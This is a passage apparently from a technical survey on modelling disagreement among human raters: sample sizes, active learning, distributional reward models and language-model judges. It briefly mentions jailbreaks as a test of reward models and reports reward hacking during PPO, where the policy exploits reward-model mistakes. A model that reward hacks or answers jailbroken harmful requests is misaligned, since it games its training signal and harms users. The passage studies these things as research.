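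A shared model can't close such a gap because it makes one prediction per text for everyone. Closing it would take a model that predicts the ratings of groups or individual raters, as in jury learning.

The gap may come from the ratings rather than from the model learning women's judgments less well. If women gave fewer ratings per text or disagreed more among themselves, their observed distributions would be noisier, and any model would score worse on them. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing each group's score with the best score possible for that group. They also note that they tested only two groups, and only on irony, where a wrong prediction does much less damage than in a task about harm.

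## How many ratings an item needs

A label distribution from five raters is a rough estimate of how the whole rater population would answer. Rough estimates can be good enough for training, because errors on similar items tend to cancel out. But measuring how divided people are over a single item takes dozens of ratings of that item.

### The error in a small sample

If a share p of the population would choose a level, and a developer picks n raters at random, the observed share has a standard error of

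√(p(1 − p) / n)

If 20% of people would choose a level, the share estimated from five raters has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 5) = 0.18, almost as large as the share itself. The chance that none of the five chooses that level is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

Small samples also make raters look more united than they are. The plain variance, which divides by the number of ratings, measures distances from the sample's own mean, and ratings lie closer to that mean than to the population's. The sample mean itself has a variance of σ²/n, and the plain variance is too low by exactly this amount on average:

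average plain variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(n − 1)/n

If the variance of five ratings is computed by dividing by n, the number of ratings, it averages four fifths of the true variance. Dividing by n − 1, as Zhang and Çöltekin did, removes this bias. Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, is also too low on average, partly because small samples miss rare rating levels, but it has no exact correction.

The table assumes that the worked example's distribution, [0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0], holds for the whole population.

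| Ratings | Standard error of a 20% share | Chance that a 20% level gets no votes | Average plain variance (true value 0.40) | Average entropy (true value 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 points | 51% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 18 points | 33% | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 13 points | 11% | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 9 points | 1% | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 6 points | under 0.01% | 0.39 | 0.93 |

A developer who compares a perfect model's predictions with five ratings per item would therefore conclude that the model predicts too much disagreement. A dataset with three raters per item will also seem to have less disagreement than one with eleven, even if the texts are equally divisive.

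The variance estimate is still noisy after the bias is corrected. In this example, the corrected variance of five ratings has a standard error of 0.25 around a true value of 0.40. All five raters agree 8% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Zhang and Çöltekin add that standard tests for two separate peaks are unstable with about five ratings.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured this noise on the smaller part of DICES. The entropy of five randomly chosen ratings correlated at only 0.50 with the entropy of all the ratings of the same conversation. With 20 ratings, the correlation was 0.79. Dawid and Skene's method, which looks for one true label, did not improve the estimates from small samples. It gave one verdict a probability above 99% for 98% of the conversations, which removed most of the disagreement.

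### Three ways to spend 10,000 ratings

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 ratings, and a tenth of the texts are sarcastic insults. On average, 20% of people would call one of these insults severe, but the share varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the developer collects n ratings for each of m insults, the variance of the estimated average share is

(0.0225 + 0.1375 / n) / m

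Here 0.0225 is the variance between texts (0.15²), and 0.1375 is the average variance between raters of the same text. The last column of the table applies to a text with a true share of 20%.

| Plan | Sarcastic insults in the data | Error in their average share | Error in the share for one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 texts, 1 rating each | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 40 points |
| 2,000 texts, 5 ratings each | 200 | 1.6 points | 18 points |
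| 200 texts, 50 ratings each | 20 | 3.6 points | 6 points |

One rating per text covers the most varied material, and with a proper loss it gives the right training target on average. But a single rating can't show whether people disagree about a text, and it makes variance regression impossible.

Five ratings per text are almost as good for learning about sarcastic insults in general. They also let the developer roughly estimate each text's variance and test whether a model confuses disagreement about a single text with differences between texts. But they are too few to show that a particular prediction is wrong. If a model predicts that 40% of raters will call a text "severe" and one of five does, the prediction could easily be right.

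Fifty ratings per text would usually reveal an error of that size, though they still leave a margin of error of about 11 points either way at 95% confidence. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 250 ratings per text. Two hundred texts would be a useful test set, though they are a small set for training.

A developer can compare the average performance of two models using a proper score and only a few ratings for each of many items, because sampling noise adds the same expected amount to both models' scores. In the worked example, that amount is 0.56/n on the Brier score with n ratings per item, or 0.11 with five. A sensible compromise might be to use 7,500 ratings on training texts, with one to three ratings each, and the other 2,500 on 50 test texts, with 50 ratings each.

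### Training with 3 to 100 ratings per item

*Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) examines how many labels a soft label needs. It draws workers one at a time from a crowd that had given 1,000 labels per item, concludes that far fewer labels would be enough, and retrains a model with 20 labels per item.

Kohli measured how the number of ratings per item affects the trained model. Kohli fine-tuned a language model with 86 million parameters on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. The soft label for each training item was the distribution of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 of its ratings, chosen at random, or of all 100. The results are averages over five training seeds, with five random selections of ratings for each seed.

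The table gives the KL divergence from the 100-rater distribution and the correlation between the model's entropy and the raters' entropy. Each percentage is the share of the improvement from the first row to the last that was achieved with that number of ratings.

| Training labels | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
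| 3 ratings | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 ratings | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 ratings | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 ratings | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 ratings | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 ratings | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Kohli concludes that KL divergence levels off near 10 ratings per item, while the entropy correlation takes about 20 to 50. These thresholds are approximate because they varied between seeds. KL divergence passed 90% of its improvement at 10 ratings with three of the five seeds and at 20 with the other two. The correlation passed 90% of its improvement at 20 ratings with two seeds and at 50 with three.

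The entropy of three ratings has a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 ratings of the same item. A model trained on three ratings per item predicted the 100-rating entropy of unseen items with a correlation of 0.57, because it had learned from thousands of noisy labels. With ten ratings per item, the entropy of the ratings is more accurate than the model's prediction, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.61.

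Kohli ran a smaller experiment to test whether the pattern holds for safety data, using the larger part of DICES, with two verdicts (safe and unsafe) and up to 58 ratings per conversation. Three ratings per conversation gave 90% of the improvement in KL but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. With 20 ratings, the figures were 97% and 90%. Kohli calls this check exploratory because the task, number of classes, dataset size and the model's earlier training all differ from the main experiment.

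The DICES result also casts doubt on Kohli's explanation for the gap between the two measures. Kohli argues that KL depends mostly on the largest share, which a few raters can estimate well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. But the DICES result involved only two verdicts, so the larger share determined the smaller one, and the gap was still 28 points.

A more likely reason is that much of the early improvement in KL comes from correcting overconfidence, which calibration can do without information on which items divide people. A model trained on smoothed majority labels, with a temperature fitted to the full distributions of held-out items, reached a KL of 0.161. Measured from that baseline, ten ratings per item achieve about two thirds of the remaining improvement, not 91%. So ten ratings seemed nearly enough partly because the original baseline was weak.

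The models trained on few ratings also benefited from ratings not counted in their training budgets. Kohli always used all 100 ratings of 467 further items to decide when to stop training. That is 46,700 ratings, seven times as many as the three-rating models were trained on.

### Why label smoothing is not a free substitute

Label smoothing needs no extra ratings, so Kohli tested it at five strengths from 0.05 to 0.5. (At 0.3, the majority label keeps 80% of the probability.) The five models had entropy correlations between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with ordinary majority labels (0.49). Training on soft labels from 100 ratings gave a correlation of 0.64 in this comparison.

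The next table divides the test items into thirds by how much their raters disagreed and gives the KL divergence for each.

| Training labels | Least contested third | Middle third | Most contested third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, strength 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, strength 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

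Strong smoothing beats soft labels on the most contested items, but it more than doubles the error on the clearest ones. The advantage of soft labels also held when Kohli trained on 80 of the raters and tested against the other 20.

A different kind of smoothing does help when items have few ratings. Kohli added a third of a vote to each of the three classes before computing the shares, so that no class had a share of zero. With ten ratings per item, this lowered KL from 0.150 to 0.137, almost as low as with 100 ratings (0.136). The entropy correlation did not improve significantly. Adding a full vote to each class made KL worse with three ratings, because there were then as many added votes as real ones.

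### More items or more ratings?

Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the 100-rating model had 33 times as many training ratings as the three-rating one. The experiment can't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should label more items or collect more ratings for each.

In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) held the annotation budget fixed. They started with a large set of single-label sentence pairs and replaced 5,000 of them with 500 ChaosNLI items that had ten labels each. KL divergence fell from 0.548 to 0.211 on one ChaosNLI test set and from 0.799 to 0.180 on the other. Accuracy against the 100-rater majority rose from 71.0% to 74.8% and from 60.4% to 69.1%. In their earlier paper, *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021), they also favour several labels for a small number of items.

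These gains are too large to credit to the extra ratings alone. The single-label items came from the original datasets, while the ten-label items and the test items came from ChaosNLI, whose items were chosen for disagreement. The model also saw the ten-label items last, so it could have learned from them that the test items are unusually contested, even if each training item had carried only one label. A fair test would compare 500 contested items with ten labels each against 5,000 equally contested items with one label each, but ChaosNLI isn't large enough for that.

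### Sending more raters to divided items

The usual objection to label distributions is their cost. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) raises this objection and notes that asking a few raters for probabilities instead of single labels may not solve the problem. People find it hard to give accurate probabilities, so a developer may still need several raters per item.

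Kohli's results weaken the objection for training, since three ratings per item already beat a majority label on both measures. Developers can also collect more ratings for items that will probably divide people. Suppose 2% of people object to half of the comments and 50% object to the other half, and the developer can afford an average of ten ratings per comment. Collecting 4 ratings for each clear comment and 16 for each divided one, instead of 10 for each, reduces the average squared error of the estimated shares by 24%. That gain assumes the developer knows in advance which comments will divide people, but Zhang and Çöltekin's models predicted the variance only moderately well.

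*Active learning* repeatedly trains a model and uses it to choose what people should label next. It usually picks the items the model is least certain about. But if raters really are split on an item, the model should be uncertain, and more ratings won't change that. Baumler and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 comparing the model's uncertainty with the raters'.

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, saw the usual rule fail on tweets about moral values. Performance fell at first, because the rule kept requesting ratings of tweets whose few raters could not agree. Their own method collects one rating at a time and also chooses who gives it, for example the person who has most often chosen the rarest label.

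On the larger part of DICES, this method used up to 38% fewer ratings than training on the full dataset and matched the raters' distribution slightly better. But picking raters at random used 37% fewer, so the method's choice of raters explains little of the reduction. Its choice of conversations can't explain it either, because each round was large enough to add a rating to every training conversation. The experiment mainly shows that about 46 ratings per conversation were as useful for training as 73.

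On the hate-speech data, van der Meer and colleagues' method used up to about 60% fewer ratings, but it matched the raters' distribution slightly less well than training on all the data did. Ordinary active learning saved as many ratings. On the tweets, their method saved less than 6%. Both datasets have only three or four ratings per item, so the method has few raters to choose from for each one.

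Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, report a larger reduction in ratings. They train a model with a separate output for each rater and choose items by the entropy of its combined predictions. On two datasets, the model performed about as well as one trained on all the ratings, while using up to 70% fewer.

Choosing raters for their unusual opinions can distort the distribution. One of van der Meer and colleagues' rules picked the rater least similar to the others. By the end, only 17% of the DICES conversations had about the right amount of entropy, compared with 64% when they picked raters at random. The rule did improve the model's predictions for the tenth of raters it predicted worst, so it may suit a developer who cares more about minority views than the overall distribution.

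Choosing which items get more ratings can also bias the recorded shares if the choice depends on ratings already collected. Suppose 20% of people would call a comment toxic. The developer asks three raters, and asks two more only if the three disagree. More than half the time, the first three all say "not toxic" and the comment gets a share of 0%. Over many such comments, the recorded share averages 16% instead of 20%. The developer can avoid this by deciding the number of raters from the text alone, or can restore the average to 20% by giving each rating, rather than each comment, equal weight in training.

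## Reward models that predict the spread of human ratings

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns to give that response the higher reward. Raters disagree about these choices too, but a model that outputs one number per response can't represent how divided they are.

The usual formula for turning rewards into choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

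P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If responses A and B have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either one, and if A's reward is higher by 2, 88% would choose A. The loss for a comparison that A won is −ln σ(r_A − r_B), so training raises A's reward relative to B's.

Suppose three of five raters choose A. If the developer trains on all five votes, the loss is lowest when the gap between the rewards for A and B is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Two situations could produce this gap. Three raters might think A is excellent and B is useless while the other two think the reverse, in which case either response leaves some people with an answer they consider useless. Or all five might find the responses almost equally good and choose nearly at random, in which case it hardly matters which one a chatbot gives. Asking more raters would make the estimate of the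 60% more precise but wouldn't show which situation produced it.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. This includes who the rater is, random lapses of judgment and differences in the instructions raters received.

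One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms low-income students.

Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, and they value the other content at 1 and the grant information at 0. The remaining 20% value the grant information at 10 and the other content at 0. The average value is 2 for the grant information and 0.8 for the other content. But the other content gets the higher reward, because 80% of comparisons favour it and comparisons don't record how much the choice matters to each person.

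Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the voting rule of the same name can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

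For example, suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C, and two other raters rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its Borda count is 60%. B wins 40% of the votes against A and all of them against C, so its Borda count is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although most raters prefer A.

This also gives raters a reason to lie. If A's three supporters falsely rank B last, B's Borda count falls to 40% and A gets the highest reward.

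A model trained on scores with squared error avoids this particular problem. It learns the average value of each response, so it would rank the grant information first, provided raters' scores are comparable. To capture disagreement as well, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a distribution of values for each response.

The distributional reward model was tested on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The combined data don't include which instruction each rater followed. The model detected this hidden context, and its scores were uncertain for responses on which the two goals conflict.

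### How often raters prefer different responses, and why

Disagreement in that test came from combining two sets of instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how often raters disagree when they all have the same instructions. They used two datasets:

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters compared each pair and said whether one response was significantly better, slightly better or tied with the other.
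- HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs in this version. The team worked out each rater's preference from the two helpfulness scores, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. (The scores run from 1 to 5 here instead of 0 to 4.)

The original release of HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs and gives aggregated scores instead of individual ones. Its creators also filtered out responses with high disagreement. Three of them worked on *Diverging Preferences*, which restored the missing pairs and released the individual ratings. A reward model trained only on the original release is unlikely to learn which responses people disagree about.

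Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters significantly preferred opposite responses.

To find out why, the team read a sample of 100 disagreements from each dataset and sorted their causes into ten categories. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

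| What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Whether a request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the chatbot is able to answer | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
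| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response described what such a server is designed to do, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both responses follow from reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and not from mistakes by raters, but their evidence only partly supports this. They judged the causes themselves, and raters may disagree about two responses of different lengths for reasons other than length. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more disagreements from each dataset, they agreed moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Errors in a response also account for a seventh to a quarter of the disagreements, and a rater who overlooked a false statement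 has made a mistake.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

The team then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. Ordinary models gave the two responses in a pair very different rewards even when raters disagreed about which was better. A model trained with squared error on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores gave an average gap of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better response, 1.34 when they significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. A chatbot trained with such rewards would learn to favour one side of a dispute almost as strongly as it favours a response that everybody prefers.

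They proposed two reward models that predict a distribution. The *mean-and-variance model* outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and treats the reward as a normal distribution, or bell curve. The difference between two rewards then also has a normal distribution. The model converts it into the answers raters could give:

1. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie.
2. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference.
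3. A larger difference is a significant preference.

The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters who give that answer. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and real shares. Raters who like one of two similar responses will probably like the other too, so the training formula also allows the two rewards to be correlated, with a higher correlation when more raters called the pair a tie.

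The *five-level classifier* is simpler, but it needs a score for each response, which only HelpSteer2 provides. It predicts the share of raters who would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and it also trains with KL divergence. It estimates how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. This product reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the classifier predicts that half of the raters would give a 1 and the other half a 5.

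Preference accuracy in the table is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicts correctly, so no model could score 100% on divided pairs. AUROC, called AUC in the retina study, measures how well the model separates divided pairs from pairs on which raters agreed (guessing gives 0.5). For models with one reward per response, the team treated a small gap between the two responses' rewards as a sign of disagreement.

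| Reward model | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, aggregated labels | 0.683 | 0.482 | 0.663 | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, all ratings | 0.678 | 0.489 | 0.648 | 0.438 |
| Squared error, aggregated scores | 0.669 | 0.488 | – | – |
| Squared error, all ratings | 0.675 | 0.481 | – | – |
| Mean and variance, trained only on which response won | 0.574 | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.549 |
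| Mean and variance, trained with KL | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.615 |
| Five-level classifier, trained with KL | 0.659 | 0.648 | – | – |

Training on all ratings did not help the Bradley–Terry model detect disagreement. A text classifier trained on every rating can learn their distribution, but the Bradley–Terry model still outputs only one score per response. A small gap between two responses' scores can equally mean that raters found them about as good as each other or that raters disagreed about which was better. The AUROC values are slightly below 0.5, so divided pairs tended to have somewhat larger gaps than other pairs, probably because responses that provoke strong opposing opinions are very different from each other.

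The five-level classifier detected disagreement best. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are divided, so a test set of 500 contains roughly 75 of them. The improvement in AUROC from 0.482 to 0.648 is about three times the expected sampling error for a test of that size, while the loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy could easily be due to chance. An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest, since the classifier would rank a divided pair and an undivided pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

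The classifier probably outperforms the mean-and-variance model partly because it learns from each response's own scores. The mean-and-variance model learns from comparisons, which show only the combined spread of two responses, so it must infer from other pairs which of the two is divisive.

### Why comparisons can't fix the scale

The weakest mean-and-variance model in the table used the loss from *Distributional Preference Learning*, which counts only which response won. Such data can't determine how large the standard deviations are. In a normal model with independent rewards, the probability that a rater prefers A is

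P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number changes the top and bottom of this fraction equally. All predictions stay the same, so no amount of binary preference data can show which version is right. Adding a constant to every mean also changes nothing.

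Graded preferences can determine the scale of the rewards. The table shows two predictions for the difference between the rewards of A and B, the second with four times the mean and standard deviation of the first. The shares are calculated using Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5.

| Raters' answer | Mean 0.25, standard deviation 1 | Mean 1, standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 11% | 45% |
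| A slightly better | 30% | 10% |
| Tie | 37% | 10% |
| B slightly better | 19% | 9% |
| B significantly better | 4% | 27% |

If raters had to choose A or B, both predictions would give A 60% of the votes. But the first describes people who hardly care, and the second describes two camps with strong opinions. The Bradley–Terry gap of 0.41 could not distinguish these two situations. This method can distinguish them because the team fixed the cut-offs in advance. If training could also multiply the cut-offs by four, the two predictions would again be the same.

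Fang and colleagues fix the scale with *anchors*, labels that record whether a single response is better than each of two fixed thresholds. If the thresholds are 2 and 4, and 84% of ratings are above 2 and 50% are above 4, then the mean is 4 and the lower threshold is one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is 2. If 98% of ratings were above 2 instead, the lower threshold would be two standard deviations below the mean, so the standard deviation would be 1. The two percentages are therefore enough to find both the mean and the standard deviation. The anchors also fix the overall level of the rewards, which graded comparisons do not determine.

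In their experiments, however, the anchor labels came from AI models instead of people. The team took scores from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and checked whether each score was above the two thresholds. Each response has only one score, so the labels contain no disagreement between raters. The predicted standard deviation may therefore partly measure how hard the AI model's score is to predict, rather than how much people differ.

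The anchors improved accuracy, but less consistently than Fang and colleagues claim. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series, scored 78.7% on RewardBench without anchors and between 79.9% and 83.8% with them. A Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares scored 79.4%. After training on MultiPref, however, the version with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek model scored 58.2% on PPE-P, a second benchmark, while the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%. None of the models they compared against received the AI judges' scores, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from predicting variance.

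### Graded labels that contain no disagreement

Two other papers train reward models on graded preferences, but neither uses several people's answers to the same comparison. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1, for example 0.75 for "slightly better", and use it as a soft label in the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −Z ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − Z) ln σ(r_B − r_A)

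They assume that Z, averaged over raters, equals the share of the population that prefers A. To make this true, they suggest telling raters who think 75% of people would prefer A to answer "slightly better". Raters then predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

The assumption can fail if raters use the words in the ordinary way. If four raters all find A slightly better, the average Z is 0.75, even though all four prefer A. The average is also 0.75 if three raters call A better (Z = 1) and one calls it worse (Z = 0). The loss is lowest at the same reward gap in both cases, so the method treats a mild consensus and a real split the same way.

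The paper's experiments can't test the assumption because their labels are synthetic and satisfy it by design. Liu and colleagues generated the labels by treating an existing reward model's scores as the true preferences. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench when trained on two-level labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five, and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. This shows that finer labels help when they are unbiased, for the same reason that soft labels are less noisy than single votes.

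*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human grades from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Each pair of responses has one grade, on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Earlier methods required developers to guess how much more a strong preference should count than a weak one. This method instead learns thresholds on the reward gap during training, so that, for instance, a gap that falls between the second and third thresholds counts as "better".

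The formula for the thresholds has the same form as CORAL's and the same limitation, because a single number, the reward gap, determines the predicted distribution. If the gap is 0, the model predicts the same distribution for a pair that every rater calls a tie as for a pair where raters are split over which response is better, even if it was trained on every rater's answer.

If the model puts every training pair between the right thresholds, scaling up all rewards and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss, so both grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds.

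Their best method had the highest average on RewardBench in three of six combinations of dataset and base model. They report that its errors are much milder than the Bradley–Terry model's, because when it ranks two responses wrongly, the average gap between their rewards is 0.50 instead of 3.83. But the penalty keeps all of its rewards small, so the two gaps aren't on the same scale. On a held-out test set, the method predicted the grade within one level for 72.5% of pairs, compared with at most 48.7% for models whose thresholds the team fitted after training.

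The table summarises where each study's labels came from.

| Study | Labels used for training | Several ratings of the same comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Human grades and scores | Yes, three to five |
| Fang and colleagues | Vote shares from people or AI judges, plus anchors from AI models | Yes, but only for the votes |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Human grades | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Grades generated from a reward model's scores | No |

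### Choosing between a plain response and a divisive one

Suppose five raters score two responses from 1 to 5. The first gets a 3 from every rater, and the second gets three 5s and two 1s. The second has a higher average, 3.4 to 3.0, and three of the five raters prefer it, so both a squared-error model and a Bradley–Terry model would favour it.

A developer who wants to avoid responses that some people find very bad can subtract part of the standard deviation:

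score = μ − λs

The second response has a standard deviation of 1.96. With λ = 0.5, its score is 3.4 − 0.98 = 2.4, which is lower than the first response's score, still 3.0. Any λ above about 0.2 reverses the ranking. The right λ depends on the task. A poem that three people love and two hate may be better than one that leaves everybody indifferent, but the same split would be worrying for medical advice.

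The penalty has a flaw, because unusually high ratings also increase the standard deviation. If four raters give a response 3 and one gives it 5, its average is 3.4 and its standard deviation is 0.8. With λ = 0.5, it scores 3.0, the same as a response that all five rated 3. With λ = 1, it scores 2.6, which is lower than the other response's score, although no rater gave it less than 3.

A five-level distribution allows a better rule. The developer could average only the lowest 40% of ratings, which gives 3 for the response with one high rating, 3 for the unanimous response and 1 for the divisive one. Or the developer could reject any response that more than a tenth of raters would give a 1. These rules work poorly with a normal distribution. A normal distribution with the divisive response's mean of 3.4 and standard deviation of 1.96 puts only 11% of ratings below 1, but 40% of the real ratings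 were 1s. It also peaks near 3, a score that nobody gave.

### Training a language model on these rewards

Few experiments have trained a chatbot with a distributional reward model. Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the reward model itself on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. Raters who judge helpfulness can score a jailbroken answer very high while those who judge harm score it very low, so the model predicts a wide spread of values. Penalising this spread greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred such answers.

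Fang and colleagues trained a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters on 20,000 examples, using PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a model to produce responses with higher rewards. They also tried the simpler *best-of-n* method, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, then scored the responses to 500 held-out prompts.

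The reward models with anchors gave the best results with both methods. During PPO, the model trained on majority labels and the normal model without anchors soon led to worse responses. The team attributes this to *reward hacking*, in which the language model learns to exploit mistakes in the reward model. They don't report the same decline for the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares, so training on vote shares may give some protection even when the reward model doesn't predict a variance.

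They also chose responses by a low percentile of the predicted reward instead of its mean. For example, subtracting half a standard deviation from the mean is equivalent to using the 31st percentile. Responses chosen at lower percentiles got higher scores from UltraRM.

UltraRM gives each response one score, which can't measure whether raters would be divided, so this result doesn't show that people with different opinions were happier with the responses. The improvement may instead come from avoiding responses whose scores were uncertain. A predicted spread can include both disagreement among raters and the reward model's own uncertainty, and the model's uncertainty may matter more for preventing reward hacking. Testing whether people with different opinions were happier would require several people to rate the trained model's responses.

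### Language-model judges that always pick a winner

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare chatbots because it is cheaper than asking people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a judge calls a tie when people are divided, using the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

| Human raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
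|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Significantly preferred opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner as often when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. In MultiPref pairs that divided people, when the prompt was potentially harmful and one response complied while the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, those that suggested professional help won 77% of the time, compared with 22% for those that plainly stated that the chatbot could not comply.

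When a prompt had several possible meanings, the judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several of them and 6.9 to responses that asked the user what they meant. A company may have good reasons to make its chatbot ask for clarification, or refuse whenever any user would consider an answer unsafe. Benchmarks that use such judges would give the chatbot a lower score for following such a policy.

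The team used their five-level classifier to look for this problem in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They ranked the prompts by how divisive the responses of five leading chatbots were, then read the top 50. In 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six ambiguous prompts, a chatbot asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different response in five of them.

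Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would make the scores fairer but leave out cases where a chatbot's refusal policy matters most, so a developer would still need a separate test of whether the chatbot follows that policy.

Language-model judges are also less reliable when people disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation. With yes-or-no labels, a judge's agreement with the most common human answer was 0.80 when three or four people had chosen that answer and 0.755 when only two had.

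### Can a language model predict the disagreement?

A language model used as a judge could predict how people's ratings would divide instead of picking a winner. Ni and colleagues found that reasoning models are worse than ordinary chat models at predicting strongly divided ratings. They also found that asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step before answering improved predictions in 70% of comparisons on divided items, while making reasoning models think for longer rarely helped. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made predictions worse in every comparison on a random sample of HelpSteer2, but improved predictions of hate speech ratings.

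The team also read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output was based on the assumption that everyone would apply the instructions in the same way, while the chat model's output accounted for how people with different backgrounds might react.

None of the language models did well on helpfulness ratings. On the random sample of HelpSteer2, the best correlation between predicted and real variance was 0.23. On the strongly divided items, the best average error in the predicted share was 0.180. The minority's share in these items was always between a third and a half, so always predicting 50% would have given an error of at most 0.167.

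One of the small models trained on human ratings had an error of only 0.094 on the divided HelpSteer2 items, which seems much better than any language model. But on the random sample, its predicted variance had almost no correlation with the real variance (0.003), so it may have predicted a nearly even split for every item. Small trained models did have the best correlations on hate speech and all three emotion tasks.

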